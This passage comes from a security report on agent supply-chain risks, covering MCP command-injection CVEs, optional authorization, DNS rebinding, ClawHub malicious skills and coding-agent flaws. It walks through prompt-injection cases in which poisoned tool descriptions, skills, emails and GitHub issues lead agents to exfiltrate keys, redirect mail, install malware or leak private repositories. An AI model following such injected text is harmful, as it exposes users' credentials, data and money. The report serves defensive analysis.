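| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Access to the interface, or a user who opened a malicious page | None |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | An account | Version 1.83.7 |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Access to the interface | None |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | An account | None |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Access to the interface | None |
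| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | An account, which anyone could create | Patched |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Network access to the application | None |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Access to the MCP management page | None |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | The ability to define an MCP task | A warning only |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | The ability to add an MCP server | Patched |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Malicious web content that the assistant read | None confirmed by May 2026 |
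| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | The ability to send an altered request | Patched |

DocsGPT's web page offered only network connections, but its server still accepted a stdio command if someone edited the request. Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, also left stdio out of its interface without blocking it on the server, but it received no CVE. OX ran commands on Letta's own production machines.

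OX also listed Langflow, without a CVE, because a visitor could use the token from its automatic login to add a stdio server. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* counted 915 publicly reachable copies and says the maintainers took from January 11 to March 18 to acknowledge the report.

Windsurf, an AI coding editor, is the only product in the table where the attack depended on a language model. Its assistant could edit the file that lists the user's MCP servers. Text on a malicious web page could lead the assistant to add a server, and Windsurf started it without the user's approval. OX found related behavior in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but those tools required at least one action from the user before the file changed.

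### How OX estimated the reach

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the company's researchers ran commands on six live services with paying customers, which is strong evidence that the flaw affected real products. The download and server counts in the title are much weaker evidence of the flaw's reach.

The download figure appears to combine several packages. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by a critic of Anthropic who has built a competing security tool, attributes 73 million downloads to the Python kit, 57 million to LiteLLM and 22 million to FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers. These total 152 million. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and installing a package that depends on the kit usually downloads the kit too, so some installations count twice. Most importantly, downloading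 the kit does not expose anyone unless an application lets outsiders choose the command.

OX found 7,374 public servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. VentureBeat reports that OX extrapolated from these to its figure of 200,000 servers, but does not explain the ratio OX used. A stdio server has no network port for Shodan to find, so the scan could only have detected applications capable of starting one. Some of those applications would have required a login or offered no way to add a server.

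An outsider cannot change a fixed command in a file that only the developer can edit. VentureBeat therefore overgeneralized when it said that any team using an agent with the default stdio transport was exposed. Smimite, who audited his company's own MCP server after reading the disclosure, also considers the finding narrower than its headline suggests.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic declined to change the design. According to flyingpenguin, it told OX that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat notes that this account of Anthropic's position came from OX and that Anthropic's only word on the record was "expected". In another reply, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic said the user had a chance to approve or deny the change to the file. That answer applies to coding assistants that ask for permission, but not to a public web form.

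Nine days after OX's first message, Anthropic updated its security policy to recommend caution with stdio adapters. LangChain and FastMCP took a similar view of their own software. LangChain holds application developers responsible for checking untrusted input.

The argument for this design is that stdio exists to start programs. Someone who can edit the configuration on a computer can normally run programs there anyway, so stdio gives them no new power. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* applies similar reasoning to malicious servers, which can already run code once started. It states that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server.

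This reasoning is sound for a file on a developer's laptop, but it fails when an application builds the configuration from a visitor's input. The kit receives the same kind of string in both cases, with no record of its source. Database functions had the same problem, which Google addressed by redesigning its own to reject ordinary strings.

OX suggested that the kits start only servers described in an approved manifest, block high-risk programs by default, or require an opt-in flag for commands that come from user input. It also wanted marketplaces to verify who published each server.

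The Flowise case complicates the second suggestion. Flowise's maintainers knew about the risk and allowed only certain programs, but OX got around the restriction because one of those programs could start others. flyingpenguin presents this as proof that developers can't fix the problem themselves. It is also evidence against putting a similar list in the official kits. A list of complete commands, including their arguments, would be safer. OX's first technical proposal was close to this. Developers would set the permitted commands in advance, and users would choose among them.

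An opt-in flag would have had the same weakness as LangChain's flags, which a hurried developer can set just to remove an error. But it might have alerted the teams behind DocsGPT and Letta that their servers could start programs. Anthropic's objection that restrictions would break stdio applies less to a flag than to a fixed list, since developers who set the flag could still start any program.

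SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* says developers are responsible for what they build, but that the number of successful attacks suggests many were failing to build safely. The mistake's spread across unrelated products makes a shared cause plausible, but doesn't show what proportion of developers made it, because OX searched for applications that had it.

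### Optional authorization

With a network server, the operator has already chosen the program and only needs to decide who may use it. MCP's first specification, in November 2024, had no authorization system. The March revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) added one based on OAuth 2.1, a common standard for granting access. The user signs in with an authorization server, which issues a token. The client includes the token in its requests, and the MCP server checks it before responding.

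Tangled's *Model Context Protocol in OCaml* includes a copy of the March text, which shows that supporting this system was optional from the start. A server with no authorization could still comply with the specification. This is reasonable for some servers, since a public weather service may not need to know who is asking, and a server on a private network may rely on other controls. But the option also lets a developer put a database tool online without deciding who should have access.

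In July 2025, the security company Knostic searched for MCP servers exposed to the internet. Goldberg writes in *Exposing the Unseen* that the researchers used more than 100 Shodan filters to look for traces of MCP and found 1,862 exposed servers. They checked 119 by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without authentication.

The check does not fully support Goldberg's conclusion that none of the servers were secure. The researchers asked what tools were available but deliberately did not run any, so some servers might have refused a tool call. Others may have been public on purpose. Still, a hand check with no exceptions is good evidence that servers without a login were common among those Shodan could find. The sample does not cover servers on private networks.

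The security company Bitsight ran a similar scan later that year. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Bitsight also obtained full tool lists from many servers without logging in, and attributes the problem to authentication being optional.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 services on April 28, four days after its scanner began collecting data, and over 21,000 by May 6. Most of the increase probably came from the scanner reaching more of the internet. Adoption had clearly grown since Knostic's count, but the difference between the two totals is harder to interpret because the methods differed.

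Of the 12,520 services, 11,379 listed at least one tool for Censys's scanner. Censys sorted them by the names of their tools:

- 1,056 offered direct access to databases.
- 687 offered control of a computer system, such as running commands or managing processes.
- About 90 had a tool with a name like `run_command` or `execute_command`.

If those last tools worked as named, an outsider could have used them to run commands without an injection vulnerability. Censys did not try them, and some of the servers were probably decoys. One was labeled as a corporate production server and listed what looked like API keys, but Censys judged the keys to be fake.

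The most common server name was LangGraph, the framework whose self-hosted version has no built-in login, with 362 services.

Censys found that 89.4% of services used the March 2025 version of the protocol. It called this version the latest, but two newer ones were already out. The percentage may partly reflect which version the scanner requested, because a server replies with the requested version if it supports it, even if it also supports newer ones.

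### Web pages that reach local servers

DNS rebinding, the attack that worked against Paperclip, lets a malicious page reach an HTTP server through a developer's browser, even if the server accepts connections only from the developer's computer. The page can then call the server's tools if the server does not require a password.

The server can refuse these requests by comparing two headers that the browser sends, Host and Origin, with a list of expected sites.

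The first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024) already required servers to check the Origin header for this reason. The June revision (2025) kept that requirement and also recommended that local servers listen only on the local machine and use authentication. The official kits nevertheless omitted the check or left it off by default.

| Official kit | Default before the fix | Fix |
|---|---|---|
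| TypeScript (CVE-2025-66414) | Protection off | Version 1.24.0, December 2025 |
| Python (CVE-2025-66416) | Protection off | Version 1.23.0, December 2025 |
| Go | Protection off | On by default for local servers |
| Java | No Origin check | Version 1.0.0 |
| Rust | No Host check | Version 1.4.0, April 9, 2026 |

These flaws affected only HTTP servers. In the TypeScript, Python and Go kits, the main danger was to servers running locally without authentication, a setup that MCP's security guidance advised against. The Java flaw could also expose a server elsewhere on the user's private network. The Java kit's maintainers acknowledged in their advisory, reproduced by Mondoo, that the missing check violated MCP's specification.

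The possible damage depended on the tools the server offered. A page that reached the wholesaler's order server could look up orders, while a page that reached a coding assistant's server might edit files or use a shell. For that reason, the Rust advisory on Mondoo warns that the flaw could lead to code execution. The Rust kit now accepts only three names for the local machine unless the developer adds others.

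This is a clearer case of an insecure default than the stdio command. The requirement was more than a year old when the first fixes came out, and a local server has little reason to accept requests addressed to someone else's website. According to the Go kit advisory on Mondoo, the new protection is on by default, so developers no longer have to know about DNS rebinding to get it.

The fixes for the five kits came out over at least four months, so attackers who read the first advisories could have looked for the same omission in the other kits. Under MCP's security policy, maintainers who receive a report about one kit should now check whether others share the flaw, so that they can release fixes together.

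Other maintainers have been slower to change the default. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026) describes an MCP server whose users had no way to check the Host header before version 0.25.0. That version added a setting for it, but the new setting and the existing one for Origin both accepted any value by default. The maintainers added a startup warning rather than stricter defaults because they wanted to avoid breaking existing installations.

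### MCP Inspector and the example servers

Some of the project's own tools had similar flaws. MCP Inspector, which developers use to test servers, has a browser page and a proxy, a helper program that runs on the developer's computer. The proxy could start a stdio server from a command in a web request. Before version 0.14.1, it did not check who had sent the request, so a malicious web page could have used it to run commands on the developer's computer (CVE-2025-49596).

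OX lists this flaw in the Inspector among earlier reports of the same core problem. But the Inspector has to start whatever server the developer wants to test, and its maintainers fixed the flaw without limiting the commands. The version released in June 2025 checks where requests come from and requires a token that the proxy creates at startup. The fix supports Anthropic's view that running a command can be legitimate, provided the software first checks who sent the request.

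The project also published reference servers, small examples that show how to connect a model to files, databases and other services. Their documentation described them as demonstrations rather than finished products, but developers used and copied them anyway.

The SQLite server pasted input directly into its database queries, which allowed SQL injection. Trend Micro reported the flaw in June 2025, after people had copied the code more than 5,000 times. The maintainers had already archived the server and did not plan to fix it, and each copy would have needed its own fix anyway. Developers had known for decades how to prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, so the flaw was a basic mistake by the people who wrote the example.

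Other example servers had errors in their access limits. The filesystem server was supposed to keep the model inside chosen folders, but it also accepted some other folders whose names began the same way (CVE-2025-53110). In January 2026, Cyata disclosed three flaws in the Git server, one of which let a caller reach code repositories outside the permitted folder. The maintainers fixed both servers and removed the Git tool that created repositories.

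Unofficial examples can spread flaws in the same way. OX's list of related reports includes CVE-2025-54994 in `create-mcp-server-stdio`, a starter kit that developers use to generate new servers.

### Changes to the specification

MCP has had five versions, named after their dates. The main changes affecting access were:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| November 5, 2024 | Required HTTP servers to check the Origin header, but had no authorization system |
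| March 26, 2025 | Added optional authorization and replaced the first HTTP transport with Streamable HTTP |
| June 18, 2025 | Required clients that use authorization to name the server a token is for |
| November 25, 2025 | Required servers to refuse a request with an invalid Origin |
| July 28, 2026 | Removed sessions and tightened the rules for clients that use authorization |

The June rule limits what someone can do with a token that reaches the wrong server. If the wholesaler's agent gets a token for its order server, that server can verify that the token was meant for it, and a mail server that receives the token should not be able to use it elsewhere. The November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specified the error that a server must return when the Origin is invalid. It also set up tiers for the official kits, with requirements for supported features and maintenance.

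Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. The July 2026 revision was largely about making network servers easier to run. According to the maintainers' post on the release candidate for the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server no longer needs to store each client's session, so an operator can spread requests across several machines without special equipment.

Under the changes in the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server that needs to keep track of a task gives the client an identifier, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. Because the model may fill in that argument, the server should check that the identifier belongs to the caller.

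The July version was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation explains that this version requires clients that use authorization to check which authorization server sent a response, if the response includes that information. These clients must also keep their credentials for each authorization server separate.

These rules apply only to software that supports authorization, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes optional. HTTP implementations that support it should follow the specification, while stdio implementations should not. A developer can therefore put a server with a command-running tool on the internet without requiring a login and still comply with MCP's authorization rules.

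## Plugins, skills and tool descriptions accepted on trust

A login controls who can use a tool but doesn't protect users from its author. Agents often gain abilities from extensions published by strangers. These extensions contain code, instructions for the model, or both. The risk depends on who reviewed the extension, what it can access, whether its text goes into the prompt, and whether its publisher can change it after the user approves it.

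### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Each one connected the chatbot to another company's service, such as a travel site, and came with a description that went into the model's prompt. OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them in its store, but the services ran on the other companies' servers, so those companies could change them afterward.

In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page fetched by one plugin could lead the model to call a second plugin without the user asking. He called this cross-plugin request forgery. The attack was mostly harmless if the second plugin searched for flights, but much more serious if it could read the user's email. OpenAI later removed a coding plugin from the store after he showed that an outsider could use it to make a user's private code public.

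Salt Labs, a security research group, found flaws in how ChatGPT plugins linked to users' accounts. ChatGPT did not check that the person completing a plugin's installation had also started it, so an attacker could trick someone into installing a plugin tied to the attacker's account. A flaw in a toolkit for building plugins could give an attacker access to a victim's GitHub account. The companies fixed these flaws before Salt Labs published them in March 2024.

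OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations that same month and ended the remaining ones in April. It had already launched GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that could also connect to outside services. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) cites an academic evaluation that traced the plugins' privacy and safety problems to third-party authorship and reliance on descriptions in ordinary language. MCP servers also have third-party authors and rely on such descriptions.

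### Tool descriptions as untrusted input

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed that a malicious MCP server can do harm through its tool descriptions alone. The company made a tool that added two numbers, hid instructions for the model in its description, and connected it to the code editor Cursor. When the user asked for a sum, the model first read private files on the user's computer, including a key for logging in to other machines. It then sent their contents to the server in an extra field of the tool call.

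Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window showed a simplified version that hid the stolen key. Approval at installation did not help either, because users typically saw only a summary of a tool while the model received the full description. The server could also change the description after the user approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull".

In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to the malicious server and a trusted email server. A tool description on the malicious server included a false rule about where to send email. Cursor's agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent did not have to call the malicious tool. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent had a currency converter from a malicious publisher, the converter's description could redirect replies meant for suppliers.

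Descriptions from all connected servers share one prompt, and Willison sees the underlying problem as models trusting any sufficiently convincing text, whoever wrote it.

Invariant Labs recommended that clients show users the full tool description and pin it, which means storing a fingerprint of the approved text and checking later versions against it. Pinning would catch a rug pull, where the description is changed after approval, but not a description that was malicious from the start. It would also miss a remote server that changes its code but keeps the same description.

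Ten days later, Invariant Labs released a scanner for malicious and altered descriptions, announced in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025). Trail of Bits, another security company, later released a protective wrapper for applications that use MCP. Both are add-ons, so they protect only people who know about the problem and install them. Cursor changed a related default in July 2025, after Check Point reported that someone could alter an approved server's configuration without the user noticing. It began asking for approval again whenever the configuration changed, but this check covered only the command that starts a server, not the descriptions the server sends.

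### OpenClaw's default permissions

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It became popular in early 2026 under the names Clawdbot and Moltbot, and inspired many similar projects. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 53 new agent projects from February 2026 and judged 36 of them similar to OpenClaw.

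By default, OpenClaw can run commands on the computer without asking the user, and it does not isolate them in a sandbox. Its maintainers call the lack of approval prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". They designed it for one trusted person, who presumably wants the agent to work without interruption. But the agent also follows instructions from extensions, so this default can give an extension's publisher much the same power as the user.

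Jamieson O'Reilly, who later became OpenClaw's security adviser, said that useful agents have to read files, use credentials and run commands. He told The Register that their value "requires punching holes through every boundary", according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. A sandbox would make some of this work harder, which helps explain why the maintainers left it optional. TechSpot reports that the sandbox was still off by default in version 2.0, released in August 2026.

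OpenClaw's network defaults are stricter, accepting connections only from the same computer and requiring a login. Even so, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 copies exposed to the internet on January 31, 2026. The security company SecurityScorecard later found 40,214, exposure that Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* attributes to widespread misconfiguration.

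Techzine instead reports SecurityScorecard's claim that OpenClaw listened on every network connection by default. The type of installation may explain the disagreement. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the container images accept outside connections by default, and users are supposed to protect them with a login. The maintainers wrote this after the scans, so it may not describe the versions that SecurityScorecard found. The counts also include copies that required a login. Since version 2.0, the installer has blocked network installations that would expose OpenClaw without a login, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*.

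### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw users can add skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is a folder containing written instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent sees a short description of each installed skill and loads the full instructions into the prompt when a skill seems useful for a task. Even a skill without code can therefore cause harm, if the agent follows malicious instructions using the access it already has.

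In early 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). ClawHub did not verify publishers' identities.

The security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. They posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities, automatic updaters and even ClawHub's own software. Most had professional-looking instructions with a list of prerequisites, one of which was malware. On Macs, the malware stole passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. The Windows version could record keystrokes.

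Two of the other six skills were working tools for searching a betting market, but using them normally gave an attacker control of the computer. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

Fake prerequisites remained the main method. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyzes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and finds fake prerequisites in 86.3% of them, though a few large campaigns account for much of the sample. A malicious software package usually runs its code when someone installs or imports it. These skills instead listed malware hosted elsewhere as a requirement, so that the user or the agent would download it. Attackers could then replace the malware without changing the skill listed on ClawHub.

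OpenClaw's default made this easier, because an agent that followed the instructions could run the installation command without asking the user. *SoK* (2026) reports that 91% of the malicious skills in the campaign contained prompt injections meant to make the agent help. An approval prompt might have stopped some of these attacks. Others contained instructions for users to run the command themselves, and a user willing to do that would probably have approved it for the agent too.

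Counts of malicious skills vary widely:

- By February 5, the security team Antiy CERT had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. One account had published 677 of them.
- By February 16, Koi's total had risen to 824, while ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills.
- *Technical Report* (2026) gives 76 cases confirmed by hand, but its researchers did not have time to check every skill their scanner flagged.
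- An earlier study, summarized in *SKILLLITE* (2026), confirmed 157 malicious skills by their behavior among 98,380 from several public registries.

Some of the variation comes from what researchers counted. Attackers often republish the same skill under a new name or account, and the 76 hand-confirmed cases include such copies. Percentages also depend on the size of the marketplace. *SKILLLITE* describes more than 800 malicious skills as roughly 20% of ClawHub, but Koi's own figures work out to about 12% in its first audit and 8% in its second.

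### What ClawHub's scans catch

After the first reports, ClawHub began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. An AI model also reads the skill and summarizes what it does. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans active skills daily in case the verdict changes. The maintainers acknowledged that a virus scan would not catch a skill that used ordinary language to tell an agent to do harm.

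ClawHub later added more checks, and a language model now combines the results into a verdict. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, studied the verdicts for 67,453 skills on May 31, 2026. ClawHub judged 206 of them malicious and 25,504 (37.8%) suspicious. The verdicts are automated, so they do not show how many skills were actually malicious.

The three scanners behind the verdicts rarely agreed. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. Some disagreement is expected, because VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware and SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. None of the three fully observes what a skill does when an agent uses it. According to a notice in ClawHub's *Audit OpenClaw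 Security* (2026), the marketplace's own review does not run the skill.

Palo Alto Networks found five malicious skills still available between February and May, after scanning had begun. Two used the fake-prerequisite method that Koi had already described. ClawHub had passed one of these and given no verdict on the other. A third skill contained a file too large for some scanners to process. JFrog had reported the skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

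The other two skills exploited the agent's role more directly. One gave financial advice from a product list that it downloaded from its publisher's website each time, and it instructed the agent to use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the recommendations after installation without editing the skill, so rescanning the skill would not have revealed the change. The other directed agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet as part of a scheme to inflate the price of a new token. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts.

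Some skills on ClawHub also used misleading names, a practice Underhill (2026) calls scope squatting in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*. According to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, the security company Manifold Security found 23 third-party skills whose name prefixes suggested that OpenClaw or ClawHub had published them. There was no evidence of malicious code. ClawHub tightened its naming rules on June 17 and had removed the skills by June 19.

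### Comparison with other software stores

ClawHub's open publishing resembles that of npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Browser extension stores are usually stricter:

| | Review before publication | Proof of origin | What the extension can access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, mid-2026 | Automated scans | Signing proposed but not yet available | Whatever the agent can access |
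| npm and PyPI | No routine human review | Publishers can attach proof of how they built a package | Whatever the program using the package can access |
| Chrome Web Store | Automated checks and some human review | The store signs the packages it distributes | What the extension requests, within limits the browser enforces |

Chrome also asks users for approval again if an update needs permissions that trigger a new warning. This only partly protects against rug pulls, since a publisher can still misuse permissions the user has already granted. Similarly, one-time approvals for automations in OpenClaw 2.0 expire when the automation's behavior changes. Before a user installs a plugin, OpenClaw 2.0 also shows where it came from.

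Stricter review does not keep everything out. Koc and colleagues cite research which found that many rule-breaking extensions in browser stores resembled ones the stores had already vetted. They also cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which found that developers could change the software behind a skill after Amazon approved it. OpenAI's plugins had the same problem.

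ClawHub differs most from a browser extension store in its permissions. An exchange-rate extension doesn't need access to the user's files, and the browser can block it. If the wholesaler's purchasing manager installs an exchange-rate skill in OpenClaw, the skill's access is by default no narrower than the rest of the agent's.

### Honest extensions with flaws

An extension can be dangerous even if its publisher means well. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku television devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It worked as described, but it could also take commands through the messaging app Telegram and a local channel, without clear limits on who could send them. ClawHub marked it suspicious rather than malicious.

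Checking the publisher's identity would not have helped, because the publisher was who he claimed to be. Signing can show that nobody altered the skill after publication, but the flaw was in the original. A default that rejected commands from unknown senders would have been a better safeguard. OpenClaw already has a similar default on most channels, where it ignores direct messages from strangers until the user approves them.

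Pinning a version protects users from a malicious update, but it can also prolong their exposure to an accidental flaw, because they keep the vulnerable version until they approve the fix. OpenClaw recommends pinning exact versions of plugins, which run inside its main process. It also tells users to inspect a plugin's code before enabling it, but few purchasing managers could do that.

Limited permissions help against both malicious and flawed skills. If an exchange-rate skill can reach only one website and no private files, it has little to steal, and an outsider who exploits a mistake in it gains little.

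### The case for open publishing

OpenClaw's founder concedes that no software able to run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is safe by default. The founder's post "How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public" argues that openness made OpenClaw improve quickly because the companies using it also helped secure it. This mainly supports publishing source code. It applies less well to a marketplace, where an attacker benefits as soon as the first person installs a malicious skill.

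A better argument for letting anyone publish is that human reviewers would struggle to check tens of thousands of skills. Koi thinks manual review could not keep up even with 2,000. Another is that blocking everything suspicious would have removed more than a third of ClawHub's skills in May, including the Roku controller. ClawHub leaves suspicious skills available with a warning, which gives users more choice but relies on them to understand the warning.

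A marketplace could accept skills from anyone without giving each one the agent's full access. The agent could run every new skill in a sandbox, with no access to files or credentials until the user granted it. This would inconvenience publishers of skills that need broad access, and some users would approve every request. A researcher quoted in Fortune says more access makes these agents "more fun and interesting" but also more dangerous.

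## Retrieved text and instructions in the same prompt

Even if the wholesaler refused every third-party skill and plugin, its agent would still read text from strangers, because it has to read suppliers' emails. An instruction hidden in an email, web page or other content that an agent retrieves is an indirect prompt injection. A malicious tool description works in much the same way, but only after someone has connected the tool, whereas anyone who knows the purchasing address can send an email.

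### One sequence of tokens

Frameworks store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. A system message holds the developer's instructions, and a user message holds the task. Assistant messages, in which the model requests tool calls, then alternate with tool messages, which hold the results. The supplier's email goes into a tool message.

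Before each run, software joins the messages in this list into one string, with markers showing where each role begins, and splits the string into tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The model receives the developer's rules, the manager's request and the supplier's email as a single sequence and predicts what comes next.

The markers have an effect because companies train their models to prioritize the developer's and user's messages over tool results, and software can stop an outsider's text from containing a working marker. But instructions in a correctly marked email can still change what the model does, because the marker records where the text came from and the model has only a learned tendency to treat such text as data.

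Developers can make the labels more prominent. Spotlighting, for example, marks or transforms untrusted text so that the model is less likely to treat it as an instruction. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites research in which attackers who adapted their wording got past 12 recent defenses, including spotlighting. StruQ, a more ambitious design, puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains a model to follow only the instructions. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that this is difficult for developers who use a model through another company's service and cannot retrain it. Maintainers whose frameworks work with many companies' models have the same problem.

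### How often models follow injected text

Model developers now publish how often injection attempts succeed in their tests, and the rates vary greatly with what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the document Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

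Newer models resist prompt injection much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6. After 100 attempts, the rate was still close to zero. The test covered 19 scenarios and came from the security company Gray Swan, working with the UK AI Security Institute. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, and its 5.1 models later improved further against indirect injection.

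TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that injections typed directly into the chat rarely succeeded against GPT-5.6, but those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. For an agent that reads email, injections through tools and outside content matter more.

These improvements probably prevent many attacks, and a developer should consider them when choosing a model. But a benchmark includes only the attacks its makers thought of, and an attacker can make unlimited attempts by sending messages to a purchasing inbox. Microsoft advises designers to assume that an attacker or a model error could cause any action that a user's prompt could.

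### Private repositories and automated coding agents

In May 2025, Invariant Labs used GitHub's official MCP server to show how an agent's existing access can turn an injection into a leak. The researchers posted a malicious issue, a kind of bug report that anyone can write, in a public code repository. When a user asked an agent to look at the issues there, the agent copied information from the user's private repositories into a public one. It could do this because the user's access token covered both public and private repositories, and nothing limited the agent to the one the user had mentioned. The GitHub server had no injection vulnerability in the ordinary sense.

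Software projects also run agents with nobody watching, to sort bug reports or review proposed changes. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has a headless mode for this purpose. A notice of April 24, 2026, in GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026), describes two flaws that affected automated use:

- Headless mode automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it, although interactive users had to approve a folder first. If the folder held an outsider's proposed code change, the outsider's settings could lead to remote code execution. The model did not have to follow any injected instruction.
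- An option called `--yolo`, which lets the agent act without asking for approval, made Gemini CLI ignore the developer's detailed list of permitted commands. A prompt injection could then run commands that the developer had meant to exclude.

Automatic trust was an insecure default. The `--yolo` flaw is harder to classify, because developers had to choose that option. But Google recommended a strict list of commands for projects that process bug reports from the public, so developers who followed its advice were still exposed.

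Google rated the flaws 10.0 out of 10 and fixed both in version 0.39.1. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists them as CVE-2026-12537. Headless mode now requires explicit trust, which Google warned would break some automated workflows. Google's ready-made component for GitHub installs the latest Gemini CLI by default, so many projects got the fix automatically, but those that had pinned an older version had to upgrade.

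Google credited Elad Meged of the security company Novee as one of two people who reported the flaws. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Meged presented related weaknesses in coding agents from three companies. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that each attack could begin with a single malicious GitHub issue.

| Agent | What Meged achieved | Response |
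|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Ran code, read files and stole GitHub and Anthropic credentials | Several patches |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Stole credentials, which could have let an attacker tamper with software that others install | New trust rules for headless mode |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Carried malicious instructions from one stage of a workflow into a more privileged one | Separated the stages into isolated jobs |

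Meged tested the agents in the companies' own repositories, with default configurations. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, notes that the companies therefore could not blame the failures on user error. Their engineers should have known the products better than any customer. Meged advised people deploying agents to "Read the defaults, not the documentation."

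Such a default can be as narrow as advance approval for one website, as in one of the Claude Code flaws. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*, the agent's web tool had advance approval for all of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. That included pages an attacker could control, so data could leave without a permission prompt. The default lasted until version 2.1.163. Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub component, each after Anthropic had patched the one before.

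Novee's findings are demonstrations and do not show how many customers ran the same workflows. Google had at least one more case of its own, which OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* summarizes. Pillar Security found that agents working on Google's Agent Development Kit could expose credentials and tamper with proposed code changes. Google deleted the vulnerable workflows.

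### The comparison with SQL injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls comparing prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous because it suggests that a complete fix is available. Developers who know web security may expect such a fix, in the form of a parameterized query for prompts.

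David C thinks prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection, because databases and language models process text differently. A database engine handles instructions and data in different ways, so a parameterized query can keep them apart. A language model only predicts the next token, and although training and marking can influence that prediction, the model has no separate way to handle data such as an email.

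He proposes thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix this problem in ordinary software, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that whoever writes the email could have direct access to every tool the model can call. Like NVIDIA, he favors limiting the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Where the remaining risk is too high, he advises against using a language model.

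David C's argument about models is persuasive, but an application can enforce a boundary elsewhere. A framework can decide which tools an agent will call before any model reads the email, just as a database parses a parameterized query before using the value. Consistent with this, he recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

He also credits better defaults with reducing SQL injection, after a decade of breaches, and fears that the same pattern will repeat with AI.

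### What a parameterized prompt would have to guarantee

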